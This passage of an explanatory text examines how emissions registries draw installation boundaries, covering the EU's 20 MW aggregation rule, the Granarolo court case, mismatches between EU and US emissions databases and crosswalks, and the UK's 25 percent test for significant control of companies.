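The top and bottom rows each produce a single entry, so a count of installations would show no difference between two countries that follow them. Their recorded emissions would differ widely, and a researcher might attribute the difference to cleaner chemical plants in the second country.

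The data that operators submit to receive free allowances partly remedy this problem. Operators must list the technical connections through which they exchange heat, waste gases, carbon dioxide or certain intermediate products with other installations or with firms outside the system. For each connection, they name the other party, the type of connection and the direction of flow. The European Commission uses this list to check that the two parties' figures agree and to avoid counting the same activity twice. Officials can also use it to reconstruct how a divided site works. The same forms have an optional field for the plant's identifier in the EU pollutant register, which uses its own reporting units.

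The forms also require operators to enter a zero in any field where they have nothing to report, because an empty cell could mean that the value is missing, irrelevant or unknown. This rule works only for operators who already file.

### Adding up to 20 megawatts

The 20 MW threshold applies to rated thermal input, which is the maximum rate at which a unit can take in fuel energy, however much fuel it actually burns. For a site that burns fossil fuel, an official can apply the rule in five steps.

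1. Draw the boundary of the installation, using the tests in Article 3(e).
2. List every technical unit inside it that burns fuel, such as boilers, furnaces, dryers, engines and turbines.
3. Leave out units with a rated thermal input below 3 MW, and units that incinerate hazardous or municipal waste.
4. Add up the rest. If the total is 20 MW or less, combustion doesn't bring the installation into the system.
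5. If the total exceeds 20 MW, cover all the installation's combustion units, including those below 3 MW, but still leave out the waste incinerators.

The Commission's guidance on Annex I gives the example of an installation with three units of 4 MW, one of 9 MW and eight of 2 MW. Only the 4 MW and 9 MW units count towards the threshold, and their total of 21 MW exceeds it. The system then covers all 37 MW, including the eight 2 MW units. If the 9 MW unit burns hazardous waste, only 12 MW count towards the threshold and the system covers none of the units.

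This means that replacing one unit can change whether the trading system covers the plant. The operator could replace the 9 MW boiler with five boilers of 1.8 MW each. The plant could still burn fuel at a rate of 37 MW, but its total for the threshold would fall to 12 MW, and the system would no longer cover any of its units.

| Units in the installation | Actual capacity | Counts toward 20 MW | Covered |
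|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 4 MW, one of 9 MW, eight of 2 MW | 37 MW | 21 MW | 37 MW |
| The same, but the 9 MW unit burns hazardous waste | 37 MW | 12 MW | 0 |
| The same, but five units of 1.8 MW replace the 9 MW unit | 37 MW | 12 MW | 0 |

The 3 MW floor saves officials from searching a factory for every water heater, but it works only if they agree on what a unit is. The Commission treats a kiln as the unit and its burners as parts of it. Otherwise a firm could count the six 2 MW burners of a 12 MW kiln separately, and the kiln would count as zero because each burner is below the floor. Six separate 2 MW boilers do count as zero, even if they do the same work as one 12 MW boiler, so a firm can still stay below the floor by buying smaller machines.

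Many other activities in Annex I have thresholds based on production. Glassmaking, for example, is covered above a melting capacity of 20 tonnes a day. Capacities within an installation are added together, so two furnaces of 12 tonnes a day exceed the threshold. Once an installation exceeds any Annex I threshold, its permit covers all its combustion units except waste incinerators. A glassworks may therefore have to pay for emissions from a boiler that would not have qualified by itself.

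The cost of emissions from the two 15 MW boilers can depend heavily on who operates them. Suppose each burns natural gas at 60 percent of capacity and so emits about 16,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If one operator runs both in one installation, their combined capacity is 30 MW and the operator needs about 32,000 allowances a year. At an illustrative price of 70 euros each, these cost roughly 2.2 million euros, less the value of any free allowances. If two operators each run one boiler as a separate installation, both installations are below the threshold and neither operator needs allowances.

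National governments can also let small installations leave the system. According to the European Commission's 2019 guidance, a country may exclude an installation that has emitted less than 25,000 tonnes in each of the last three years, provided that equivalent measures to cut emissions are in place. If the installation burns fuel, its capacity must also be below 35 MW. The pair of boilers would exceed the emissions limit at 60 percent of capacity but would meet both limits at 45 percent, when they emit about 24,000 tonnes between them. Hospitals can qualify under the same article, and a separate option covers installations that emit less than 2,500 tonnes a year. Two identical plants can therefore have different obligations if only one of their governments uses an exclusion.

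Measuring capacity also counts equipment that rarely runs. A data center with ten backup diesel engines, each with a rated thermal input of 5 MW, has a total of 50 MW and exceeds the threshold, even if it only tests the engines for a few hours a year. The US program excludes emergency generators from its combustion category. EU countries can choose to exclude reserve and backup units that ran for no more than 300 hours in each of the last three years.

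### How the rule has changed since 2005

The original Annex I of *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) listed "combustion installations" above 20 MW. When the system began in 2005, some national authorities took this phrase to mean only plants that burn fuel to produce electricity, steam or hot water, while others took it to mean anything that burns fuel, including furnaces that heat a product directly.

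The difference could be very large at a chemical site with, for example, a 15 MW steam boiler and a 100 MW furnace for cracking hydrocarbons. Under the narrow reading, only the boiler counts and the site is left out, but under the broad reading the total is 115 MW and the site is included. That would bring in up to 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if the site burns natural gas. Both authorities would have applied the law in good faith, and nobody could have told from the emissions totals alone which reading a country had chosen.

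A revision that took effect in 2013 replaced the phrase with "combustion of fuels in installations" and added a list of units that includes furnaces, kilns and dryers. This settled most of the disagreement about which machines count. But the revision also made the boundary of an installation more important by changing the aggregation rule. The 2003 text required adding up the capacities of activities that one operator carried out "in the same installation or on the same site", while the later text requires this only for activities in the same installation. Two unconnected 15 MW boilers at opposite ends of one operator's site counted as 30 MW under the old wording, but now do so only if an official decides that they form a single installation.

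The next major changes came in an amending directive (EUR-Lex, 2023). An operator who replaces gas boilers with electric ones may fall below the 20 MW threshold, leave the system and lose its free allowances, which discourages the investment. Since 2024, one of the changes has let operators choose to stay in if their combustion capacity falls below the threshold because they changed their production process to cut emissions. The option lasts until the end of the current or next five-year period. Under the US program's exit rule, a facility that drops below the threshold has no such choice.

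The main change to the system's boundary in 2026 concerns plants that burn wood and other biomass. Previously the system excluded installations that used only biomass, apart from fossil fuel to start up or shut down. Now it excludes an installation if biomass that meets the EU's criteria produced more than 95 percent of its emissions, on average, over an earlier five-year period. For example, a heating plant that emits 100,000 tonnes a year, 96,000 from wood and 4,000 from oil, was in the system in 2025 but is excluded in 2026. Its 4,000 tonnes of fossil emissions disappear from the registry, although it still burns the same amount of oil. A similar plant with 94,000 tonnes from wood and 6,000 from oil stays in the system.

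On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed further changes in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The accompanying *Annexes to the Proposal for a Directive* (2026) would delete the words "or municipal" from the exemption for waste incinerators in step 5. If the change becomes law, a unit that burns municipal waste inside an installation already above a threshold would come under that installation's permit, while a unit that burns hazardous waste would stay exempt.

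### The dairy that sold its power unit

Granarolo, an Italian dairy company, needed an emissions permit for its factory at Pasturago di Vernate because the factory's heat plant has a capacity of more than 20 MW. In 2013 it built a cogeneration unit of less than 20 MW on the same site, and the Italian authority added the unit to the permit. Four years later Granarolo sold the unit to the energy company E.ON, gave E.ON rights over the land around it, and agreed to buy electricity and heat from the unit for twelve years. Granarolo then asked the authority to take the unit's emissions off its permit. The authority refused, and an Italian court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which gave its judgment in *Sentenza della Corte di giustizia dell'Unione europea* (2021).

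The Italian authorities had a strong case on the facts. Nothing physical had changed, and pipes and cables still joined the unit to the factory. Granarolo could buy the unit back at any time, and E.ON needed its consent to carry out works. If E.ON delivered less energy than the contract required, it had to cover the extra cost of buying energy on the market. The authorities also argued that the aggregation rule is meant to stop operators from splitting up their emission sources until most small and medium plants fall outside the system. On its own, the unit was below 20 MW, so E.ON would need no permit for it and Granarolo would owe fewer allowances.

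The Court disagreed on almost every point, though it left the Italian court to verify the facts. On the installation, it held that a technical connection is physical and cannot depend on the contract between buyer and seller. It then asked whether the cogeneration unit served the listed activity, which was burning fuel in the heat plant. Supplying energy to the dairy as a whole was not enough, because almost every industrial activity has some energy connection. The connection must form a distinctive part of the listed activity's technical process. Granarolo's heat plant could keep running if the cogeneration unit broke down or closed, so the two were separate installations.

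This is consistent with the coal store case. In both, the boundary depended on whether the plant could run without the other equipment, and distance mattered very little. EPZ's coal store was inside the boundary even though it was 800 metres away, because the power station could not run without its conveyor. Granarolo's heat plant could run without the power unit, so the unit was outside the boundary despite being on the factory's own site.

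The Court looked at the contract to identify the operator. E.ON had acquired the unit and the documents needed to run it. E.ON could raise output and sell electricity to the public grid, or cut output and pay compensation. Granarolo's buy-back option, price discount and right to approve works did not give the company control over the unit's operation or emissions. Granarolo was therefore no longer the operator and was entitled to have its existing permit updated.

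The Court of Justice of the European Union also rejected the argument about evasion. The aggregation rule adds up capacities within an installation and cannot be used to decide who operates a unit or to join two installations together. But the Court noted that EU law prohibits abuse, including purely artificial arrangements that have no economic reality and serve only to gain an advantage. It saw no sign of abuse in the sale, since E.ON ran a genuine business of its own.

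If the technical connection depends only on physical facts, and the sale changed none of them, the power unit was presumably a separate installation from the day Granarolo built it. Since it was below 20 MW, it may never have needed to be on the permit. The Court did not say so, and its formal answer requires both that the two plants be separate installations and that the seller no longer be the operator. But a firm in Granarolo's position could argue that it can remove such a unit from its permit without selling it.

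The sale of an essential part of an installation would be harder to judge. If EPZ had sold its coal store to a logistics company that ran it independently, the store would still have passed the technical tests. There would then have been one installation with two operators, but the Commission's guidance allows only one. The Court didn't have to resolve this conflict in Granarolo's case, because the power unit failed the technical tests anyway. The wording of its answer suggests that a change of operator alone would not remove the store from the installation.

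The case was also easier because the heat plant was above 20 MW by itself, and the Court noted that it stayed in the system after the sale. If the heat plant and the power unit had each been 12 MW, and the authority had treated them as one 24 MW installation, dividing them would have removed both from the system. The Court's reasoning seems to permit that too, unless the arrangement was artificial.

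### Keeping totals constant when an installation splits

The EU does better than the US at removing the incentive to split installations, at least where free allowances are involved. Many industrial operators receive some allowances free, based on how much they produced in earlier years. The rules in the European Commission's 2019 guidance require the total free allocation to be the same before and after a split or merger, so that firms can't get more free allowances by splitting an installation.

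When an installation's boundaries change, the operators recalculate their past data as if the new boundaries had existed from the start of the reference period. If an installation split in 2022, each new operator had to submit figures for 2014 to 2018 covering only its own part, and an independent verifier checked them. Together, the figures had to add up to those of the original installation. A researcher with access to them could trace each part back to before the split. The public totals don't allow this when a US oil company sells half the wells in a basin.

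The guidance also limits who can split an installation. Each new installation needs its own permit and a different operator. Authorities must assess splits within a corporate group, and the Commission tells them to examine the group's structure to make sure that the same operator isn't running both halves. But the guidance does not forbid two companies in the same group from being different operators, whereas the US test of common control would normally keep a parent and its subsidiary together. A subsidiary with its own staff and budget could therefore make more difference to an EU boundary than to a US one.

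These protections also have a gap, because the rules define a split as a division into installations that each hold a permit. If one part drops below the threshold and leaves the system, as Granarolo's power unit did, authorities treat the event as a change in the remaining installation's activity level, not as a split. The procedure that rebuilds the history of both parts therefore doesn't apply when one of them disappears from the registry, which is when a researcher would need it most.

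### Broad boundaries and their costs

When an installation's boundaries are uncertain, the Commission favours drawing them as broadly as possible. A broad boundary makes small units more likely to exceed 20 MW together, and makes identical sites less likely to be treated differently because one authority saw three installations where another saw one. It also discourages operators from splitting installations, since they would have to actually separate the equipment, not just describe it as separate.

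How much this matters in practice depends on how often firms divide or shrink plants to avoid the system, which the court cases don't show. The Italian court described Granarolo's sale as a step taken for efficiency, and a dairy may have good reasons to let an energy company run its generator. The registry is little help, because a plant kept at 19 MW has no entry. Researchers would need a list of plants on both sides of the threshold, such as the registers of combustion plants between 1 and 50 MW that member states keep under a separate air pollution law. An unusually large number of plants just below 20 MW would suggest avoidance but not prove it, since manufacturers sell boilers in standard sizes and engineers may have chosen them before the system began in 2005.

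Some operators instead gain from staying in the system, because their free allowances exceed their emissions. Before 2026, this could be true of a heating plant that burned almost entirely wood, since it received free allowances for its heat but owed allowances only for the small amount of fossil fuel it burned. Its operator had a reason to keep burning a little oil and to prefer a broad boundary that kept its boilers above the threshold.

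Broad boundaries also have drawbacks. In the Commission's 37 MW example, the eight smallest units make up 43 percent of the capacity, and the operator has to monitor all of them because the larger units total 21 MW, just over the 20 MW threshold. Widening the boundary doesn't remove such jumps in coverage and can make them bigger, since more equipment enters or leaves the system together. A single entry for a large site also doesn't show which part of it emits.

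A boundary that includes a neighbor's equipment also creates a legal problem. It may make an operator responsible for fuel it doesn't buy and machines it can't turn off, yet an authority can grant a permit only if it is satisfied that the operator can monitor and report the emissions. The Granarolo judgment also limits wide boundaries, because an ordinary energy supply between two plants no longer justifies treating them as one installation. The Commission's advice isn't binding, so an authority that prefers narrow boundaries can keep them until a court rules otherwise.

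The advice is probably right for an authority that mainly wants to avoid missing emissions, since a missed plant leaves no record, while a plant included unnecessarily can apply for an exclusion. It is less useful for comparing countries, which requires the same boundary everywhere, whether broad or narrow. For such comparisons, the list of technical connections is more useful than another attempt to define "site", because it lets a researcher regroup the three chemical plants, provided that at least one of them is large enough to file.

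## Why one plant has different figures in different registries

Most large factories in the EU appear in two public emissions databases: the log of the emissions trading system and the EU pollutant register, which covers carbon dioxide and 90 other pollutants. A factory's carbon dioxide figure can differ between the two. The figures may cover different equipment (a difference of boundary) or count emissions from the same equipment differently (a difference of method). Someone may also have entered a wrong number.

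### Site, facility, installation and part

The EU is changing the pollutant register's reporting unit. A regulation of April 2024 replaces the register's rules with those of an Industrial Emissions Portal. The European Commission's *Guidelines on how to apply in practice definitions* (2025) explain the four units that countries must report, each inside the one before: site, facility, installation and installation part.

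What counts as one site depends mainly on geography. A road, railway or river running through a site doesn't divide it, and fences and land ownership don't determine where it ends. Nearby activities must also have an operational, economic or technical connection to count as one site. In one of the Commission's examples, three adjacent facilities form two sites because one is an independent brewery with no connection to the other two.

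What counts as a facility depends on who operates it. A facility consists of all the installations, or parts of installations, that one person or company operates on one site. Fish farms are an exception, because the owner of the pens reports all the emissions even if other firms keep fish there. The US greenhouse gas program uses "facility" to mean adjoining property under common ownership or control, so facilities in the two registries may not be comparable.

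Whether two sites count as one installation depends on how strongly they are technically connected, which national authorities judge. The guidelines describe a refinery that pipes naphtha, a raw material for plastics, to a petrochemical plant next door. The refinery has other customers and the plant could buy naphtha elsewhere, so an authority could call the connection weak and count two installations. If one company operates both, they still form one facility.

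In the portal, equipment with different operators always counts as separate installations, however strong the connection. If EPZ had sold its coal store to another operator, the store would have become a separate installation in the portal. The trading system's rules do not settle whether the sale would have had the same effect under that system.

Installation parts are mostly large combustion plants and waste incinerators. Boilers and engines of 20 to 50 megawatts (MW) also count as parts if they don't belong to an installation that needs an industrial emissions permit.

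### A power station with one operator or two

The guidelines apply these levels to a power station with two gas turbines of 100 MW each, a 45 MW boiler and a 10 MW emergency diesel generator. If one company operates the whole station, it is one site, one facility and one installation. The generator belongs to the installation because it only provides emergency power. The turbines are also listed as installation parts. They count as one part of 200 MW if they share a chimney or the authority decides that they could, and otherwise as two parts of 100 MW each.

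Now suppose one company operates the turbines and another operates the boiler and the generator. There is still one site, but it has two facilities with one installation each, even if the authority issued a single permit for the whole power station. The country then splits the installation "virtually" by reporting two installations to the EU and leaving the permit unchanged. The smaller facility still exceeds the portal's 50 MW threshold for combustion, because 45 MW and 10 MW add up to 55 MW.

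The split can also remove emissions from the register. The EU register has carbon dioxide figures only for plants that emit more than 100,000 tonnes a year, according to Bogachev and Venmans (2026) in *The Effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on Emissions*. If the power station burns natural gas at about 60 percent of capacity, the turbines emit roughly 210,000 tonnes and the boiler 50,000, which is below the threshold. The table is based on the assumption that the portal keeps the same threshold.

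| | One operator | Two operators, one permit |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1 | 1 |
| Facilities | 1 | 2 |
| Installations | 1 | 2 |
| Carbon dioxide emitted (tonnes) | 260,000 | 260,000 |
| Carbon dioxide in the register (tonnes) | 260,000 | 210,000 |

The trading log would contain all 260,000 tonnes in both cases, because each half of the power station is above the trading system's 20 MW threshold. A researcher who compared the databases would find 50,000 tonnes missing from the register, although both operators had reported correctly.

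### Moving the reports from facilities to installations

Under the old register, operators report their releases by facility. Under the portal, they report by installation, starting with data for 2027, which countries must submit in 2028. The unit is changing because EU law regulates industrial pollution through permits for installations, and officials want figures that match what they regulate. Most facilities contain a single installation, so the change should make little difference to them. But the operator of the refinery and the petrochemical plant reports one series of figures up to 2026 and two from 2027.

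To connect the old series with the new ones, countries must continue to identify the parent facility of each installation. A researcher can then add up the figures for installations that share a parent and compare the total with the facility's earlier figures. The European Environment Agency did something similar when it used old identifiers to link register data from 2007 to 2017 to the facilities and installation parts in its current database, then asked countries to confirm the results.

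Adding up the installations' figures gives a facility's total only if every installation has a figure. The guidelines' examples on wastewater compare each installation's releases with the thresholds separately, so a facility above the 100,000-tonne threshold for carbon dioxide could consist of installations that are all below it. ArcelorMittal's steelworks in Hamburg is a possible case. According to Industry Decarbonization's *Visualizations of Inconsistencies in European Emission Data*, its ironmaking plant emitted 55,444 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, its electric furnace 44,358 and its rolling mill 47,950. Their total of 147,752 tonnes would require a figure if they were one unit. If the authority treated them as three installations, none would need a figure, and the parent identifier would link three records with no emissions figures to add.

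The threshold doesn't explain all the gaps at Hamburg. The ironmaking plant alone emitted more than 230,000 tonnes every year from 2013 to 2021, but the register has no carbon dioxide data for it.

Reporting by installation makes the series steadier when companies trade equipment. In one of the guidelines' examples, three companies share a pharmaceutical site. Energy Ltd runs the boilers, Pharma Ltd makes the drugs and Supply Ltd makes solvents in two unconnected reactors. If Pharma bought both solvent reactors, the number of facilities would fall from three to two, but there would still be four installations. If Pharma bought the boilers instead, the number of installations could change too, because the boilers supply heat to Pharma's reactors and the guidelines say the two could be considered a single installation if they had the same operator. Neither purchase would change the site, so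 site totals are the safest figures to compare over many years, as long as nothing on the site falls below a threshold.

### Matching the pollutant register with the trading log

The journalist Hanno Böck points out in *Greenhouse Gas Emission Data* that the register and the trading log share no identifier. Operators can enter their register number when they apply for free allowances, but that field is optional. In 2025 Jan Abrell, Mirjam Kosch and Leonard Stimpfle published a table that links the two databases. Before that, researchers had to do most of the matching themselves.

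Bogachev and Venmans matched the trading log with the national pollutant registers of France, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, which have thresholds of 10,000 tonnes or less. Their program accepted company names that differed by at most one added, removed or replaced letter, and it also used postcodes and other information. They then manually checked the matches and placed the trading entries that the program had missed. They ended up with 5,559 installations, of which 1,970 were in the trading system. Allowing one wrong letter catches a typing error, but it doesn't help if one database lists a subsidiary and the other lists its parent.

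The high correlation between the matched figures is only weak evidence that they agree. Bogachev and Venmans cite a correlation of 0.989, from a 2023 study by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, between emissions in the pollutant registers and in the trading log. But if every figure in one database were 20 percent higher than in the other, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The largest plants also dominate the result, and plants that nobody managed to match don't affect it.

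Some emissions usually remain unmatched. ETC/CME, a group of research institutes that works for the European Environment Agency, matched the trading log with data on power plants and their fuels but could not assign a fuel to 5 percent of power-plant emissions (ETC/CME 2021).

Registries' figures for an individual plant can differ far more than the correlation suggests. These are Industry Decarbonization's figures for ArcelorMittal's steelworks in Dunkirk, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

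| Year | Trading log | Pollutant register | Register higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 2% |
| 2013 | 7.9 | 11.9 | 51% |
| 2016 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 85% |
| 2018 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0% |
| 2023 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3% |

A gap that opens in one year and closes five years later looks more like a change of boundary than a measurement problem. Steelworks often pipe waste gas from their blast furnaces to a power plant that may be a separate installation. If the trading figures stopped including that gas in 2013 and the register figures stopped in 2018, that would produce roughly this gap. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. Böck got no explanation from the companies whose data looked wrong and no answer from the French authorities.

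The same kind of boundary affects figures for the whole steel industry. Vanegas Hernandez (2025), in a presentation for the think tank Sandbag, shows that most installations labeled as iron and steel production in the trading log are stand-alone finishing plants. The log doesn't link a steelworks to the coke ovens, lime kilns and power plants that operate as part of it. Vanegas Hernandez used maps to find these installations and moved their emissions into the steel sector, without changing any installation's own figure. The sector then accounted for about a quarter of all industrial emissions in the trading system.

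The two databases also count biomass differently, and regrouping doesn't fix that. The trading system generally counts carbon dioxide from sustainable biomass as zero, but the pollutant register includes it. A paper mill that emits 300,000 tonnes from wood and 50,000 from oil would have 350,000 tonnes in the register and 50,000 in the trading log. *Immediate deployment opportunities for negative emissions with BECCS* (2017), a Swedish study of carbon capture at biomass plants, explains that the register also has an optional field where countries can separately report emissions that don't come from biomass. Five countries, including Germany, appeared to fill it in for only some of their facilities. If the field is empty, the plant may burn only biomass, or the country may not have supplied the figure. The field was empty for three Swedish facilities in the study, and Sweden's own register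 was needed to establish that all their carbon dioxide came from biomass.

The two figures for Alcoa's aluminum smelter in Iceland differ because of both method and an apparent error. In 2013 the trading log listed 583,627 tonnes and the register 532,000. The trading figure also includes perfluorocarbons, strong greenhouse gases that smelters emit, which explains the modest gap through 2018. In 2019 the trading log listed 557,975 tonnes and the register 536. The register records releases in kilograms, and somebody probably entered the number of tonnes instead, which made the figure too low by a factor of a thousand. The register's 2019 figure for an Icelandic ferrosilicon plant is too low by a factor of a million.

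Böck reported the Icelandic figures to the European Environment Agency in June 2025. The agency asked Iceland's data reporter for clarification, got no reply, and closed the enquiry in September. The errors were still there after the December update. Böck considers the trading data more reliable because money depends on them, and independent auditors do verify them. That is a reasonable presumption for a single plant, but for some purposes the register's figure is the right one, such as a study of everything that comes out of a paper mill's chimney.

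### Matching US power plants

Differences caused by method are easier to separate from differences caused by boundary for US power plants, because two federal agencies publish figures for the same plants. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) calculates emissions from the fuel that plants burn. EPA's eGRID database uses measurements from instruments in the chimneys of many larger plants and fuel data for most of the others. *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets* (Ackerman and Sundquist, 2008) compares the two agencies' 2004 figures for 2,900 matched plants.

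The national totals differed by 3.5 percent, while the figures for individual plants differed by an average of 16.9 percent, measured as the absolute difference between a plant's two figures divided by their average. The totals are much closer because figures that are too high for some plants in a database offset figures that are too low for others.

| Group of plants | Number | Average difference in total emissions |
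|---|---|---|
| All matched plants | 2,900 | 16.9% |
| Burning wood, waste and other unconventional fuels | 252 | 78.9% |
| Burning coal, oil or gas | 2,648 | 11.0% |
| Coal, oil or gas, with EPA figures from chimney instruments | 828 | 16.6% |
| Coal, oil or gas, with both figures from fuel data | 1,535 | 5.5% |
| Coal, oil or gas, with both figures from fuel data and no useful heat output | 898 | 1.9% |

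The large gap for wood and waste comes mostly from accounting. EPA counted emissions from biomass as zero and subtracted 70 percent of those from solid waste, while EIA apparently did neither. For a plant that burns only wood, EPA's figure can be zero and EIA's 100,000 tons, a difference of 200 percent, which is the highest this formula allows.

When a plant sells both heat and electricity, someone must decide how much of its emissions to attribute to the electricity, which is similar to deciding where the plant's boundary lies. Among the coal, oil and gas plants that both databases classified as selling heat and electricity, total emissions differed by 12.7 percent on average, but emissions from electricity alone differed by 37.9 percent. Another 267 plants were classified this way in only one of the databases.

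For the 898 plants in the table's last row, both agencies start from fuel data and have no heat to allocate, and the average gap between their figures is under 2 percent. If the researchers had often matched the wrong plants, large gaps would appear here too. Most of the disagreement among the other plants therefore probably comes from differences in method, although simple plants may also be easier to match correctly.

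A later study, *Bias present in US federal agency power plant CO2 emissions data*, found a median difference of less than 3 percent across US facilities. Some individual facilities had large differences, according to ASU News' *Power-plant data flawed, ASU team finds* (2016).

The national totals have since moved even closer together. In a joint report with EPA, EIA (2025) compared the agencies' 2022 totals for the power sector. EIA's was 1,539 million metric tons and EPA's national inventory had 1,545 million, a difference of 0.4 percent. The gap closed once the report treated municipal waste the same way in both. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because EPA's inventory takes much of its fuel data from EIA, and the totals would agree even if that shared data were wrong.

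### What crosswalks can and can't do

EPA's *Power Sector Data Crosswalk* is a table that matches entries in EPA's emissions data to entries in EIA's data on fuel and electricity. EPA focuses on equipment that burns fuel, such as boilers, and EIA focuses on generators. Both agencies call this equipment a "unit", according to Catalyst Cooperative's *EPA CAMD to EIA Power Sector Data Crosswalk*, which documents an updated version of the table. The two kinds of unit don't always match one to one, because several generators can share a boiler and several boilers can serve the same generator.

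Joining databases through a crosswalk can cause errors even if every link is correct. Suppose two boilers emit 300,000 and 100,000 tons and feed steam into a common pipe that drives three generators. The crosswalk needs six rows to connect each boiler with each generator. A researcher who joins the databases and adds up the rows counts each boiler three times and gets 1.2 million tons instead of 400,000. To avoid this, the researcher has to treat the boilers and generators as one group. Catalyst Cooperative creates identifiers for such groups, but warns that they may change from one release to the next.

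Sometimes researchers can compare two registries only by combining entries into larger groups. If one registry combines the first two of the three buildings of size 4 and another combines the last two, their entries will be 8 and 4 in one registry and 4 and 8 in the other. A perfect crosswalk shows which entries overlap, but not how much of an 8 belongs to the middle building, so researchers can compare only the totals of 12. If one registry's units fit entirely inside the other's, as installations fit inside facilities in the EU portal, researchers only need to add up the smaller units.

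Crosswalks also need someone to maintain them. EPA built its crosswalk from 2018 data and last released a new version in October 2022. Catalyst Cooperative runs the code on data from later years, but neither organization has since added to the list of manual matches. Singularity Energy's *open-grid-emissions*, another project that combines the two databases, adds its own. Two researchers can therefore get different results from the same government data because they used different crosswalks.

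An identifier that the registry assigns and requires in every filing avoids much of this work. The EU's parent facility identifier is therefore a better remedy than a table that outsiders reconstruct from names and postcodes. It would be even more useful if the trading log also required it, and if each link recorded its start and end dates and whether one unit equals, contains or overlaps the other. Researchers could then have spotted a change of boundary at Dunkirk without guessing.

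But even a perfect identifier can't supply emissions that nobody had to report, such as those of the 50,000-tonne boiler. EPA's emissions data cover fossil fuel units above 25 MW, while EIA's data cover plants above 1 MW, so many small plants in EIA's data have no matching EPA record. An identifier also can't convert a figure that includes biomass into one that excludes it, unless the registry records the biomass part separately. In Iceland, linking the databases made the errors easy to find, but the authorities still had to correct them.

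Linking plants also doesn't identify the companies connected to them. *A collection, standardisation and matching process to link EUTL accounts*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the EU Transaction Log (EUTL) doesn't directly represent companies, so researchers have to match its accounts with a separate company database to find out which firm is connected to an installation.

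## The 25 percent test for control of a company

Once a researcher has traced a power plant to a UK company, the UK's register of people with significant control (PSCs) is meant to show who controls that company. For most companies, this depends on whether somebody holds more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, which is easy to work out when people hold their shares directly. When they hold them through another company, the rule can require somebody with an 18 percent interest to be registered but leave out somebody with 45 percent.

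### The five conditions

The definitions are in Schedule 1A to the *Companies Act 2006*, which Parliament added in 2015. A person is a PSC of a company if they meet at least one of five conditions:

1. They hold, directly or indirectly, more than 25 percent of the shares.
2. They hold, directly or indirectly, more than 25 percent of the voting rights.
3. They hold, directly or indirectly, the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board.
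4. They have the right to exercise "significant influence or control" over the company, or actually exercise it.
5. They have such influence or control over a trust, or over a firm that is not a legal person, and its trustees or members meet one of the other conditions.

A company needs to consider condition 4 only for people who meet none of conditions 1 to 3, so it matters mainly for people with few shares or none. The UK Government has published separate guidance on this condition, *Statutory guidance on the meaning of significant influence or control over companies* (2026).

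### How to count to 25 percent

Holding exactly 25 percent doesn't make somebody a PSC, because the tests require more than that. One reason to draw the line there is that changing a UK company's constitution takes a special resolution, which needs at least 75 percent of the votes cast. If everyone votes, a shareholder needs more than 25 percent to block the change alone. The schedule applies the same idea to bodies that don't decide matters by voting at general meetings. It treats the right to block changes to such a body's constitution or overall policy as having more than 25 percent of the votes.

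The share test uses nominal value, the face value a company gives a share when creating it. This may be a penny even if an investor pays thousands of pounds for the share. Suppose a company has 100 voting shares of £1 each and 100 non-voting shares of 1p each, and its constitution gives 90 percent of the profits to the non-voting shares. An investor who owns all the non-voting shares has £1 of nominal value out of £101, or about 1 percent. The investor fails both the share test and the voting test but receives 90 percent of the profits. In a company without share capital, the share test depends on a person's right to capital or profits, so an investor with the same right to profits would pass it.

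The voting test covers rights to vote at general meetings on all or nearly all matters, and excludes votes the company itself holds. People can therefore become PSCs without buying shares. If four people each own 25 of a company's 100 shares, none of them is a PSC. If the company then buys one share from one of them and cancels it, the other three each have 25 of 99 shares, or 25.3 percent, and become PSCs. If the company keeps the share instead, the other three still each have exactly 25 percent of the shares, but they become PSCs because they each have 25.3 percent of the votes.

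Under the UK government's guidance, PSCs report their share in one of three bands instead of as an exact percentage: more than 25 but not more than 50 percent, more than 50 but less than 75 percent, or 75 percent or more. Two people who each own half of a company are both in the lowest band. So are two people who each own 26 percent of a company whose remaining 48 percent is held by many small shareholders. The two companies' entries look the same, and a PSC who goes from 26 to 50 percent stays in the same band.

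### Joint holders, allies and nominees

If two people own shares jointly, each counts as holding all of those shares. A married couple that jointly owns 30 percent therefore appears as two PSCs in the lowest band, and a reader who adds up the entries will overstate what the couple owns.

The same happens when people agree to act together. If Anna has 15 percent and Ben has 12 percent, neither is a PSC. But if they have a joint arrangement, meaning they have agreed in advance how they will use all or nearly all their rights together, each counts as holding 27 percent and both must register. The arrangement can be an informal understanding or a custom rather than a contract, provided it has some stability.

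Holdings on the register can therefore lawfully add up to more than 100 percent. In *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, Jofre and Knobel (2025) describe a company with 41 PSCs, each declaring between 25 and 50 percent of the votes. They call the entries clearly inaccurate because the total would far exceed 100 percent, and they recommend automatic checks to catch such cases. The entries may well be wrong, but the total doesn't prove it, because 41 people who jointly held 30 percent of the votes, or had agreed to use them together, would have to file exactly these entries. An automatic check would need to account for joint holdings before rejecting an entry.

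If a nominee holds shares in their own name on behalf of somebody else, the shares count as that other person's. Likewise, if Carl can use his votes only as Dora instructs, they count as Dora's votes. A bank that takes shares as security for a loan doesn't normally become a PSC, as long as it can use the rights attached to the shares only to protect or recover the value of its security, or in the borrower's interest.

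### When the register names a company

A PSC is by definition an individual, with exceptions for governments and a few other bodies. But many companies belong to other companies, so a company's entry sometimes names a parent company instead. The parent must meet one of the five conditions, and it must either be required to report its own PSCs or have voting shares on certain stock markets. If several companies in a chain qualify, the filing company lists only the one nearest to it.

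For example, if a person owns UK company C, which owns UK company B, which owns UK company A, then A reports B, B reports C, and C reports the person. A reader has to open three entries to find out who ultimately controls A. Reporting this way saves a large group from filing the same name for every subsidiary, but a reader can't reliably trace A to the person if any of the three entries is wrong.

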